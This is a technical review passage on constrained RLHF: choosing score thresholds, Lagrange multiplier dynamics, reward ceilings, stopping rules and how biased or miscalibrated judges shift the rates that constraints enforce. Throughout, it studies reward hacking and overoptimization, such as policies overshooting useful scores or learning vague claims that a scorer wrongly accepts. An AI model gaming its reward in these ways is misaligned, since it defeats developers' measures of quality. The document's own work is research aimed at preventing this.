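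The simplest candidate is the training loss, which every run already records. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared rules for stopping runs on a shared computing cluster, using only simulated runs with artificial loss and quality curves. In 60% of the simulated RLHF runs, quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell. In the rest, it kept improving.

| Rule for stopping a run | Share of hacking runs caught | Share of healthy runs stopped by mistake |
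|---|---|---|
| Training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Held-out quality score falls twice in a row | 99.3% | 1.5% |

The loss performed poorly because Zhang and colleagues made it level off at the same stage in both kinds of simulated run. This result illustrates why a loss plateau may be uninformative but doesn't show how often that is true in real training. The successful rule still needs a second measure of quality, the held-out evaluation.

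That rule is also sensitive to noise. When the standard deviation of the noise in the quality score rose to 0.12, the rule caught only 69.6% of hacking runs and stopped 14% of healthy ones. Frequent grading makes false alarms more likely near a flat peak. If true quality is level and the noise is independent, any three consecutive scores have a one-in-six chance of being in falling order, and over 30 evaluations a false alarm is almost certain. Developers who grade every 20 steps should therefore average neighboring checkpoints, or wait for a drop clearly larger than the noise, and then go back to the best checkpoint.

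## What happens when the threshold is set too low or too high

Every method of finding a proxy point leaves some error, so training thresholds will usually be at least slightly wrong. The harm depends on the size and direction of the error, and on the rule training follows when a component's average score passes its threshold. Moskovitz and colleagues compared several such rules on their dialogue task, using thresholds of 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR, both taken from their fitted surface.

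### Four ways to use a threshold

All four rules use PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Rule, with its name in the paper | What training maximizes | What happens once a component passes its proxy point |
|---|---|---|
| Reach at least the threshold (µ-PPO) | Negative KL | The component's weight shrinks toward zero, but training on other components can still raise its score |
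| Stay below the threshold (All-PPO) | A weighted sum of the components | A growing penalty pushes the score back down |
| Hit the threshold exactly (ξ-PPO) | Negative KL | The component's weight shrinks and can become negative, which pushes the score back down |
| Penalize squared distance (PPO-SAT) | Minus the weighted squared distance from each threshold | The penalty grows with the distance, but its weight stays fixed |

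The paper's formula for the squared penalty, $-\sum_i \alpha_i (r_i - \theta_i)^2$, is flawed because it compares the score of a single response, $r_i$, with a threshold, $\theta_i$, that is a target for the average. An intent score is always 0 or 1. With a threshold of 0.48, the squared distance from the threshold is 0.52² = 0.270 for a line with the right intent and 0.48² = 0.230 for a line with the wrong intent. If the program applies the formula to each response as written, it rewards getting the intent wrong. The same would happen with any pass-or-fail component whose threshold is below one half.

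In the rules with multipliers, Moskovitz and colleagues kept each component's weight $w_i$ within fixed limits to make training more stable. The policy update combines the signals as

$$\Big(N - \sum_i w_i\Big) A_0 + \sum_i w_i A_i$$

where N is the number of components, $A_0$ measures how much better than expected the policy did on the task reward, and $A_i$ does the same for component i. Weights range from 0 to 1 for minimums and from −1 to 1 for exact targets. With two components, the task reward loses all its weight when both $w_i$ reach 1.

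The exact-target and minimum rules gave the best evaluation scores over five seeds, beating ordinary training with tuned fixed weights. The exact-target rule finished slightly ahead, possibly because the average intent score kept rising past its threshold under the minimum rule. The maximum rule kept both scores below their thresholds but gave worse results.

Moskovitz and colleagues also trained for 384,000 steps, three times the 128,000 for which they had chosen their settings. Exact targets held up better than fixed weights, which keep rewarding higher scores after a component has passed its proxy point. They ran this test with three seeds and left out the other rules.

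### Swings around an intermediate threshold

The researchers attribute the maximum rule's weaker results to instability. The rule rewards a higher score while capping it. When the score is below the cap, the multiplier shrinks and the score rises. By the time the multiplier has grown enough to stop the rise, the score is well past the cap, and the penalty then drives it too far down.

*ReLOAD* (Moskovitz et al., 2023) trained a simulated robot to walk while keeping its height below a limit. Over a single run, the robot alternated between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground. This alternation did not occur when the limit was near the top or bottom of the possible range, because one of the two objectives dominated. A proxy point is usually in the middle of a component's range, where alternation is most likely.

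A small model shows why it helps to use negative KL as the task reward. Let x be the distance of the average score from its threshold, and let m be the surplus push on the score from its current weight. With a step size η and a KL pull of strength κ, the updates are

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,(m - \kappa x), \qquad m \leftarrow m - \eta x$$

For κ below 2, each update multiplies the size of the swings by about $\sqrt{1 - \eta\kappa + \eta^2}$. With η = 0.1 and no KL pull (κ = 0), the swings grow by 0.5% per update and are 2.7 times as large after 200 updates. With κ = 0.5, they shrink by 2% per update and almost disappear by then. Real training is noisier and less regular, but this simple model fits the finding that both rules with a KL objective did better than the maximum rule.

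The usual theory guarantees only that the average of all the policies during training converges to the right solution, but developers deploy the last policy, as *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* points out. That paper proposes the same kind of remedy as *ReLOAD*, which replaces the current gradient $g_t$ with $2g_t - g_{t-1}$ to anticipate the next change and damp the swings. *ReLOAD* proves that correcting only the multiplier's updates isn't enough in general, so the policy's updates need the correction too.

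Freezing the multiplier at its correct value would also stop the swings, but it might not enforce the threshold. In one of *ReLOAD*'s toy tasks, the task reward and the constrained score are identical, and the policy is allowed to earn at most half the maximum. The correct multiplier is 1, which makes the reward minus the penalty zero for every policy, including one that always breaks the limit. A KL term removes this tie by favoring one policy over the rest.

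Plots that average several runs can hide oscillation. If five runs swing out of step, their average typically swings less than half as much as any one of them. Moskovitz's team therefore included a plot of a single dialogue run in which both scores and both multipliers oscillate. The caption attributes the run to the maximum rule, but the axis uses the scale that the paper lists for exact targets, so the exact-target rule, which performed best, may also be prone to oscillation.

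### Thresholds 10% too low and 10% too high

Moskovitz and colleagues tested their thresholds directly by repeating the exact-target runs with both thresholds 10% lower and then with both 10% higher.

| | Intent threshold | METEOR threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% lower | 0.432 | 0.207 | Quality rose faster at first, then leveled off lower |
| Proxy points | 0.480 | 0.230 | Best final quality |
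| 10% higher | 0.528 | 0.253 | The policy overshot the useful range and ended worse |

The lower thresholds were easier to reach, so the KL term could start pulling the policy back toward the starting model earlier. With the higher thresholds, the KL term had almost no effect, and training kept raising the component scores after they had stopped being useful. In another comparison, thresholds from the joint surface performed better than those from separate sweeps.

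This is the most direct evidence that thresholds at the proxy points work best, but it comes from five seeds on one task with an artificial evaluation score. The paper plots the results without giving the size of the differences. It also tests only one size of shift and always moves both thresholds up or down together. Since the middle setting did best, the peak along this line is within 5% of it if quality follows a parabola, but could be anywhere between the two shifted settings if quality only rises and then falls. In either case, a pair with one threshold higher and the other lower could still do better.

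A 10% shift was also large for these components. The plots of the single-component runs cover intent scores from about 0.44 to 0.50 and METEOR scores from about 0.18 to 0.23. The intent shift of 0.048 is most of the plotted intent range, and both higher thresholds are above the plotted ranges. The policy may have been unable to reach them, in which case the test shows the effect of an impossible target and is weak evidence about a threshold that is only slightly too high.

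Percentages are generally a poor way to describe threshold errors. Adding 10 to every intent score would leave every preference unchanged, but a 10% shift in the threshold would grow from 0.048 to 1.048. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* extends this point to individual prompts. Adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt also preserves every preference, but it changes what an absolute threshold means. Setting the threshold as a required improvement over the starting policy avoids this problem, because the constants cancel when both policies answer the same prompts. Errors can then be expressed as a share of the improvement from the starting policy to the proxy point, which makes them easier to compare across components.

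### Errors in the same and opposite directions

Near a smooth peak the loss grows with the square of the error, so a small error in a threshold costs little. With two components, the loss also depends on how the errors combine. Suppose the intent threshold is off by x, the METEOR threshold is off by y, and the policy reaches both thresholds. In an invented example, let the loss in evaluation score be

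$$\text{loss} = 40x^2 + 60y^2 - 60xy$$

| Intent error (x) | METEOR error (y) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| +0.048 | +0.023 | 0.06 |
| −0.048 | −0.023 | 0.06 |
| +0.048 | −0.023 | 0.19 |
| +0.048 | 0 | 0.09 |
| +0.024 | +0.0115 | 0.01 |

The first two rows use the same shifts as the 10% test. Reversing one shift more than triples the loss, because the last term of the formula then adds to the loss instead of reducing it. On a surface like this one, shifting both thresholds in the same direction is a mild test, because setting one too high and the other too low does much more damage.

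Correcting only one threshold can increase the loss. If both are too high, as in the first row, moving the METEOR threshold back to its proxy point raises the loss from 0.06 to 0.09. When the intent threshold is 0.048 too high, the best METEOR threshold is 0.024 above its proxy point. A developer who finds an error in one threshold should therefore check the other before changing either.

The signs depend on how the components interact. If the last term were +60xy, errors in the same direction would lower quality more than errors in opposite directions. In the formula, quality also falls equally fast above and below the peak, whereas real quality may fall much faster on one side.

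A run whose scores oscillate can meet its constraints on average and still produce a poor final policy. Suppose the intent score swings smoothly between 0.1 below and 0.1 above its proxy point, while METEOR stays at its own. The average intent score equals its proxy point, but by the same arithmetic the average loss is 40 × 0.1² / 2 = 0.20, slightly more than for the opposite errors in the table.

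### Ceilings on the reward for each response

A reward ceiling is another way to limit a component. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) replaced each score r with min(r, 5.0), so a response that scored 7 earned no more than one that scored 5. They trained Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, and had DeepSeek-V3 judge how often its responses beat the starting model's. Lowering the ceiling reduced the average score and raised the win rate. Increasing the KL penalty coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect. The researchers describe only benefits from lowering the ceiling, so this sweep shows the harm of setting a limit too high but not the point at which a limit becomes too low.

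A proxy point is an average, so it works poorly as a ceiling on the scores of individual responses. Suppose the proxy point is 2.5, and half the responses score 1 while the other half score 4, so the average is already 2.5. With a ceiling of 2.5, training still rewards raising the low scores but doesn't reward lowering the high ones. Once the low half reaches 2.5, the average is 3.25, well past the proxy point.

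The method that Fu and colleagues recommend uses a gradual ceiling. It subtracts the score of the starting model's response to the same prompt from the new response's score, then uses the usual preference formula to turn the difference into a predicted chance that people would prefer the new response. That chance is the reward, so the reward can't exceed 1. Across the methods that only reshaped the reward, the judged win rate at first rose with the predicted chance, then fell once the chance exceeded about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of about 1.4 points over the starting model's response. Unlike a limit on the raw score, this limit stays the same if all of the reward model's scores shift by a constant.

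Applying the formula to the raw score, without subtracting the reference score, gave much worse results. If responses to a prompt typically score around 4, the curve is already at 0.98 and almost flat, so better responses get hardly any extra reward. With the subtraction, training starts at the steepest part of the curve on every prompt.

Overshooting lowered the win rate in some experiments. When Llama3.1-8B was trained on the unmodified reward with GRPO, an algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt, its win rate fell from about 68% to 52% while the average score kept rising. With the gradual ceiling, the win rate still fell, but only to about 62%. GRPO may partly undo the ceiling because it divides differences between rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses. Rewards of 0.98 and 0.99 can then produce as strong a training signal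 as rewards of 0.2 and 0.8.

The method did little to improve the best checkpoint. It mainly kept quality near the peak for longer, which made it less important to stop training at exactly the right time. One model, Qwen3-4B-Base, showed no sustained decline even without a ceiling. With GRPO, it finished slightly better without the ceiling (about 84%) than with it (81%).

### What the multiplier measures

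Because the program adjusts a multiplier for every threshold, it is tempting to use the multiplier's final value to judge whether the threshold is right. Let V(θ) be the best task reward that any policy can achieve while meeting the thresholds θ. At the solution, raising one threshold slightly changes V by

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta_i} = -\mu_i$$

The multiplier is therefore the amount of task reward lost for each extra point in the threshold. When the task reward is negative KL, this loss is the additional KL needed to raise the component's average score by one point.

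Suppose the starting model's helpfulness scores follow a normal distribution with an average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1. The smallest KL that raises the average by Δ is Δ²/2. A threshold of 2.5 requires a KL of 1.125, and the multiplier is 1.5. Raising the threshold to 2.6 takes about 0.15 more KL, which is the multiplier times the 0.1 increase.

This calculation doesn't use true quality, so the multiplier would be 1.5 whether the proxy point was 2.0, 2.5 or 4.0. The multiplier would locate the proxy point only if the task reward were true quality. The slope of true quality is zero at its peak, so the multiplier would also be zero there. But a program that could measure true quality at every update could train on it directly and wouldn't need a proxy.

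*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (July 2026) tests a range of thresholds for cost, a measure of harmfulness, and shows how the multiplier changes with the threshold. It uses best-of-20 selection on a fixed Llama-3.2-3B model, scoring each response by its helpfulness minus the multiplier times its cost.

| Limit on average cost | Multiplier | Average cost reached |
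|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.503 |
| −3.50 | 0.066 | −3.641 |
| −4.00 | 0.605 | −4.131 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.376 |
| −4.50 | 17.373 | −4.519 |
| −5.00 | No solution | – |

A limit of −3.00 had no effect, because the average cost was already −3.503 without any penalty. Tightening the limit from −4.25 to −4.50 made the multiplier ten times as large but lowered the average cost by only 0.14. In the idealized version of the problem, the multipliers at two limits bound how much the objective, helpfulness minus a KL penalty, falls when the limit is tightened from one to the other. It falls by between 0.15 and 0.42 points from −4.00 to −4.25, and by between 0.42 and 4.3 points from −4.25 to −4.50.

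These limits were safety requirements, not estimates of a proxy point, and the researchers didn't measure true quality at each one. In a separate test with the limit at −4.00, they compared multipliers of 0, 0.6 and 2.0. Independent scorers rated the responses chosen without a penalty as highly harmful, but GPT-4o mini's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness hardly changed across the three multipliers. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o mini merges the two qualities, since its ratings of them had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the independent scorers. Whichever evaluator is closer to human judgment, this test can't show whether the limit was too low or too high, because it varied only the multiplier.

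The right penalty weight is also hard to guess in advance. *LACONIC* (2026) trained models to solve math problems within an average budget of 1,000 tokens and tried fixed multipliers of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05 on the length penalty. Small values barely shortened the answers, and large ones cut accuracy. A multiplier that adjusted during training did better at the same budget. The developers still chose the budget, and the multiplier only set the penalty needed to keep to it.

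### Thresholds that no policy can reach

The quadratic picture assumes that the policy reaches its thresholds. As a threshold approaches the limit of what the policy can achieve, the Lagrange multiplier can grow without bound, as the jump from 1.662 to 17.373 suggests. Beyond that limit, the constrained problem has no solution. Convergence proofs usually exclude this case by assuming that some policy strictly satisfies every constraint (Slater's condition).

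When the target is impossible to reach, training continues and the multiplier keeps growing because the shortfall never closes. In the bounded version that Moskovitz and colleagues used, the weights on both components rise toward 1, and the weight on negative KL falls toward 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. The policy then trains on the component scores with almost no KL penalty, which is how overoptimization arose in the original sweeps. This would explain why the KL term had little effect in the runs with higher thresholds.

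When a threshold is too high to reach, the final quality depends mainly on how long the run lasts. Once both weights are close to 1, raising the threshold further changes almost nothing, while another 100,000 steps could lower quality a lot. A parabola fitted to the results at lower thresholds can't predict this loss.

Thresholds can also conflict even when each is reachable alone, as with the very high METEOR and very low intent targets that the dialogue policy couldn't meet together. One unreachable threshold can cause the policy to miss others, depending on how the program divides the weights. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a version in which the weights always sum to 1, so raising one lowers the rest. Suppose the task reward, helpfulness and safety each start with a third of the weight, and the program sets the weights in proportion to the exponentials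 of three adjustable numbers. If an unreachable safety target raises its number by 3, safety takes 91% of the weight and leaves less than 5% each for helpfulness and the task reward. Helpfulness might then miss a threshold it could easily have reached.

Whether a threshold is reachable depends on the method as well as the model. A fixed model choosing among 20 responses could not reach the threshold of −5.00, but training might reach it by making rare, safer responses common. A developer therefore has to check during the run. If a score stays short of its threshold while its weight is stuck at the maximum, that is a sign the threshold is out of reach. Lowering it lets the KL term work again, but finding the best reachable value still requires a measure of true quality.

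## How a biased scorer moves a correctly placed threshold

Scorer errors can also make a sensible threshold impossible to meet. Suppose a developer wants a model to refuse at most 10% of harmless requests, but the scorer gives an average refusal score of 0.16 even to a model that never refuses. Then no policy can satisfy the constraint. Han worked out how such errors change what a threshold enforces and tested the result on a vision-language model.

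### Ranking and average level

A constrained run needs accurate rankings for the policy update and an accurate average score for the multiplier, but the policy update can tolerate many ranking errors. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that GRPO-style training with a pass-or-fail checker moves in the right direction as long as the checker passes a larger share of correct answers than of wrong ones. A checker that passes 60% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones meets this condition. But if only 20% of the answers are correct, it passes 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 50% = 52% of all answers, so a constraint requiring 50% correct answers would count as met.

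AUC, the usual test of a scorer, can't detect this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. Reward models trained on preferences can be especially badly calibrated. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* reports that when one such model's scores were converted to probabilities, only 47% of the responses given a probability of 0.90 were correct.

An early constrained method, *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), dealt with part of the problem. It trained a cost model on comparisons and on "safe" or "unsafe" labels, so that a score of zero marked the boundary. The first cost model ranked 74% of pairs correctly and classified 96% of responses correctly. But keeping the average cost below zero doesn't limit the share of harmful responses. If 90% of responses score −1 and 10% score +5, the average is −0.4 and the constraint is met. *Safe RLHF* therefore includes an adjustable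 offset. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) used a cost model from the same project with a threshold of 1.495, chosen because it balanced helpfulness and harmlessness well.

### Why the enforced rate is ε − b

Let h be the true rate of some unwanted event, such as harmful help, and let b be the scorer's average bias, so that its average score is h + b. With a limit of ε, the multiplier λ changes after each batch by

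$$\lambda \leftarrow \min\big(\lambda_{\max},\; \max(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(h + b - \varepsilon))\big)$$

Han's Proposition 1 describes where λ can come to rest. If it rests between zero and the cap, the change must be zero, so h + b = ε and the true rate is

$$h = \varepsilon - b$$

If λ stays at zero, its change can't be positive, so h is at most ε − b. If λ stays at the cap, its change can't be negative, so h is at least ε − b. The examples below use Han's settings of ε = 0.10, η = 0.5 and a cap of 10.

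| State of the multiplier | Bias | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | +0.04 | The average score is 0.10 when the true rate is 6%, so training holds the true rate at 6%. |
| Switched off | −0.15 | The policy's true rate is 22%, but its average score is 0.07. The multiplier stays at zero and the rate stays at 22%. |
| Stuck at the cap | +0.16 | Even a true rate of zero gives an average of 0.16. The multiplier grows by at least 0.03 per update and reaches 10 within 334 updates. |

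A biased scorer has the same effect as a misplaced threshold. Since h + b − ε equals h − (ε − b), the multiplier moves as it would with a perfect scorer and a threshold of ε − b. If the scorer adds the same b to every response, the policy updates match too, because the differences between responses don't change. A bias of +0.04 does the same harm as setting the threshold 0.04 too low, but it is harder to notice because the training log shows the average score at its target.

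The formula also holds for a minimum, such as a helpfulness threshold, but the failures are reversed. Overrating can switch the minimum off, and underrating can push its multiplier to the cap.

The bias usually depends on the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the average for a yes-or-no judge that flags a share s of real cases and a share f of the rest:

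$$\text{reported rate} = s\,h + f\,(1 - h)$$

With s = 0.9 and f = 0.3, the judge overstates any true rate below 75% and understates any above it. Safety limits are usually low, so false alarms matter most. If f exceeds ε, no policy can meet the limit as measured by the judge.

A judge that misses most cases has the opposite effect. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught about a fifth of the known fault patterns in customer-transaction agents and in one test reported no faults. With s = 0.2 and no false alarms, the measured rate would not exceed a 10% limit until the true rate passed 50%.

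### A refusal score that was 0.16 too high

Han ran 80 training updates on Qwen3-VL-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. One constraint limited harmful help to 10% on 120 harmful prompts, and another limited refusals to 10% on 200 harmless ones. The scorer was a frozen 4-billion-parameter model. Following *LLM-as-Jev* (2026), Han asked it yes-or-no questions about each response and used the probabilities it assigned to the answers.

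On labeled responses to harmless prompts, the average refusal score was 0.18, while a separate judge, Qwen3.8-Max, classified 2% as refusals. The scorer's bias was therefore +0.16, so meeting the constraint would have required a true refusal rate of −6%, which is impossible. At an average score of 0.18, the multiplier should grow by 0.04 per update, reaching 3.2 after 80 updates. In Han's runs it reached values between 1.5 and 3.0 and was still climbing. The growing multiplier put pressure on the model not to refuse, which worked against the limit on harmful help.

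Han then corrected the scores used in the constraints and repeated the training. The table gives averages over three seeds, with harm measured on 1,037 new adversarial prompts and over-refusal on 100 new harmless ones.

| Training | Harmful responses | Over-refusals | Final harm multiplier | Final refusal multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 8.9% | 1.3% | – | – |
| Constraints with raw scores | 7.6% | 2.7% | 2.10 | 2.42 |
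| Constraints with calibrated scores | 4.8% | 4.0% | 1.92 | 0.00 |

Calibration lowered harm in every seed. Over-refusal rose by about three prompts in 100 compared with no constraints, which is too few to measure the increase precisely, but it stayed well under the 10% limit. On HADES, a benchmark of harmful requests that Han used in neither training nor calibration, harm was 28.9% without constraints, 23.6% with raw scores and 12.8% with calibrated ones. A biased constraint can also increase harm. An 8-billion-parameter model already met both limits, and adding the constraints with raw scores raised its harm rate from 3.7% to 4.7%.

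If a constant bias is equivalent to a misplaced threshold, moving the threshold by the same amount should undo it. Han tried this in a single-seed comparison with a different form of the policy update, raising the refusal limit from 0.10 to 0.26. As predicted, the refusal multiplier ended at zero. But harm was still 9.5%, compared with 7.1% when Han calibrated both scores. The harm score had its own error, which a fixed threshold shift could not correct because it changed during training. The score was 0.24 too low early on, although its average bias over the whole run was only −0.02.

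The 4.8% harm rate doesn't show that a 10% threshold enforces a 10% rate. The limit applied to the training prompts, and harm on the new prompts was below 10% even without the limit. In one calibrated run, the judged harm rate on training prompts over the last 20 updates was 3.2%. If the multiplier had settled, this rate would have been near 10%, so the multiplier was probably still falling from an earlier high, and harm might have risen again in a longer run.

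### Distorted scores and a sweep of thresholds

Han tested the three states more directly with a second scorer, Jev, a model built to return probabilities for typed questions. Its biases were initially small, at −0.03 for harm and +0.06 for refusal. Han raised Jev's probabilities to a power in the constraints only, which changed their average but not their order.

| Scores used in the constraints | What a score of 0.10 becomes | Harm multiplier (one seed) | Harmful responses (three seeds) |
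|---|---|---|---|
| Raised to the power 0.3 | 0.50 | 10, the cap | 7.1% |
| Unchanged | 0.10 | 1.42 | 7.5% |
| Calibrated | Depends on the fit | 1.84 | 5.8% |
| Raised to the power 3 | 0.001 | 0 | 12.2% |

Each version reached the same state in all three seeds. The inflated scores gave a respectable 7.1% only because the cap happened to be 10. A different cap could have given a different result with the same threshold.

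Han also varied the harm threshold, using Jev's unmodified scores and one seed.

| Harm threshold | Harmful responses | Over-refusals | Average harm score at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2% | 4% | 0.23 |
| 0.20 | 12.0% | 2% | 0.15 |
| 0.10 | 7.6% | 3% | 0.12 |
| 0.05 | 6.5% | 3% | 0.09 |

Tighter thresholds led to less harm, although training had not yet reached the tightest one after 80 updates. The size of the effect is uncertain because the 0.10 threshold reduced harm by 5.7, 4.6 and 0.2 points across three seeds.

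### Fitting the calibration map

Han corrected the averages with isotonic regression, which finds the rising step function that best fits a set of labels. The program sorts labeled responses by raw score. Wherever the labels fall as the score rises, it merges neighboring responses and gives them their average label. In this invented example, 1 means that the judge counted the response as a refusal:

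| Raw score | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's label | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Calibrated score | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |

The raw scores average 0.40, and the calibrated scores average 0.33, the same as the labels. With about 200 labels for each question, Han's maps reduced both biases to about 0.01 on responses left out of the fit. That is a small sample for isotonic maps, which tend to overfit with far fewer than 1,000 examples, according to Debian's copy of *calibration.py* from the scikit-learn software library.

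The map also gives some responses with different raw scores the same calibrated score. In the example, three responses all get 0.33, so the policy update can no longer rank them. Han therefore kept raw scores in the main reward and used calibrated ones only in the penalties and the multiplier updates. In a single-seed test with Jev, using calibrated scores everywhere raised harm from 5.7% to 7.0%.

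The labeled responses came from various points in an unconstrained training run, because a map fitted only to the starting model's responses may not suit responses from later in training. The refusal bias stayed between 0.14 and 0.18 throughout, but the harm bias changed a lot. With maps fitted to these labeled responses, the calibrated averages in one constrained run stayed within 0.03 of the judged rates from update 20 onward.

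Other work shows the risk of reusing a correction. Lee and colleagues' formula can be solved for h to give a corrected rate, which they show remains valid on new data if s and f stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that s and f can differ between models. On biology questions, a correction shared between two models made the more accurate one look worse. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, a map fitted to other models' answers worked well on the full training set but gave an average of 0.28 on hard problems, where 17% of answers were correct.

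A developer could also refit the map during training. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) tests highly rated proposals between stretches of training and updates its scorer with the results. For a constraint, the developer would need to label a random sample of responses instead, because the constraint's average includes low-scoring responses too.

### How GRPO can cancel the multiplier

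Even an accurate multiplier may not affect the policy, because GRPO divides each reward's difference from the prompt's average by the standard deviation. On a harmful prompt, with raw scores throughout, Han's reward for a response with harm score p is 1 − p minus a penalty of λp, or

$$r = 1 - (1 + \lambda)\,p$$

Suppose four responses have harm scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. With λ = 0 their rewards are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. With λ = 4 they are 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 and −2.5, which are five times as far apart. The standard deviation is also five times as large, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 in both cases. Raising the multiplier λ from 0 to 4 therefore doesn't change the update. *SetGRPO* (2026) confirmed the general rule that shifting or stretching all of a group's rewards leaves GRPO's training signal unchanged.

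With a calibrated penalty, the cancellation isn't exact because the penalty and the main reward use different scores. The multiplier can then change how responses compare within a group, but it can't give harmful prompts more influence overall. When Han used calibrated constraints with standard GRPO, the harm multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, yet harm was 10.2%, compared with 8.9% without constraints.

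Two methods keep the multiplier's effect. The first is to skip the division, which gave 6.1% harm with calibrated scores over three seeds. The second, from *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, standardizes the main reward and each penalty separately before applying the multipliers. Han used the second method for the 4.8% result, and it moved the policy about twice as far in KL as the first.

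Standardizing the sum causes another problem when there are several constraints. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* shows that each component's effective weight is its multiplier times its own standard deviation, divided by the sum's standard deviation. Raising one multiplier changes the denominator and therefore every other weight. In a driving task with a 99% target for staying on the drivable area, standardizing the sum achieved 88.7% in real scenes, while standardizing each part achieved 92.8%.

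Skipping the division by each prompt's standard deviation can slow learning. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, 2026) found that this division helped a model with 1.5 billion parameters but made no clear difference at 7 billion.

### Chosen limits and the judge's own errors

Han's 10% limits are safety requirements, not proxy points. Han checked harm, refusals and general knowledge, but not how useful the remaining answers were, so the experiments can't show whether overall quality peaks at those rates.

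Calibration also passes on the judge's mistakes. Qwen3.8-Max supplied the labels for the maps and graded the final models, so an error in its idea of harm would affect both. If the judge's rate differs from people's by $b_J$ and the calibrated scorer still differs from the judge's by $b_S$, a settled constraint enforces a human-judged rate of

$$\varepsilon - b_S - b_J$$

Han had one person label 200 responses. With the sample weighted to represent the full set, the person rated 11.2% of responses harmful and the judge rated 9.9% harmful. If the same gap held on the training prompts, a 10% limit calibrated perfectly to the judge would allow about 11.3% harmful responses by human standards.

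Labels from a different model, Llama-3.3-70B, gave maps that worked almost as well, with 6.6% harm compared with 6.1% when Han skipped GRPO's division. The result therefore doesn't depend on one judge's quirks, but two language models can still make the same mistake.

### Applying the result to helpfulness and factuality

Han did not test helpfulness or factuality, so what follows is inference. The ε − b result should still apply to them, because it depends only on comparing an average with a threshold. How much the result matters depends on where the threshold came from.

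A proxy point measured with the same scorer already includes that scorer's bias. Suppose a sweep finds that quality peaks when the average factuality score is 0.80 and the true share of supported claims is 70%. The bias is +0.10. If it is still +0.10 during constrained training, a threshold of 0.80 correctly holds the true share at 70%. Calibrating the scores without converting the threshold would introduce an error, because training would then aim for a true share of 80%. In general, the true average that training enforces is

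$$\text{true average at the peak} + b_{\text{sweep}} - b_{\text{run}}$$

Only a change in bias moves the threshold. If the policy learns to write vague claims that the scorer wrongly accepts, and the bias grows to +0.18, the threshold will fall to a true share of 62%.

A threshold stated as a true rate is more vulnerable to scorer bias. In Roit and colleagues' summarization experiment, the entailment model's pass rate was 37 to 44 percentage points higher than people's. If a developer had required half of the summaries to be fully supported, the model's scores would have met that constraint from the start, even though people judged only 27% to be supported. The closest existing case of a factuality constraint is *CARGO-VL* (2026), which limits how often a vision-language model gives unsupported answers or declines to answer.

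Calibrating helpfulness is harder because helpfulness isn't a yes-or-no event with a true rate. One option is to have people compare the helpfulness of the policy's responses with that of the starting model's, then fit a map from the difference in scores to the chance that people prefer the policy's response. The threshold would then be a win rate. A developer would still have to find the win rate at which overall quality peaks, and collect new comparisons during training to check that the map is still accurate.
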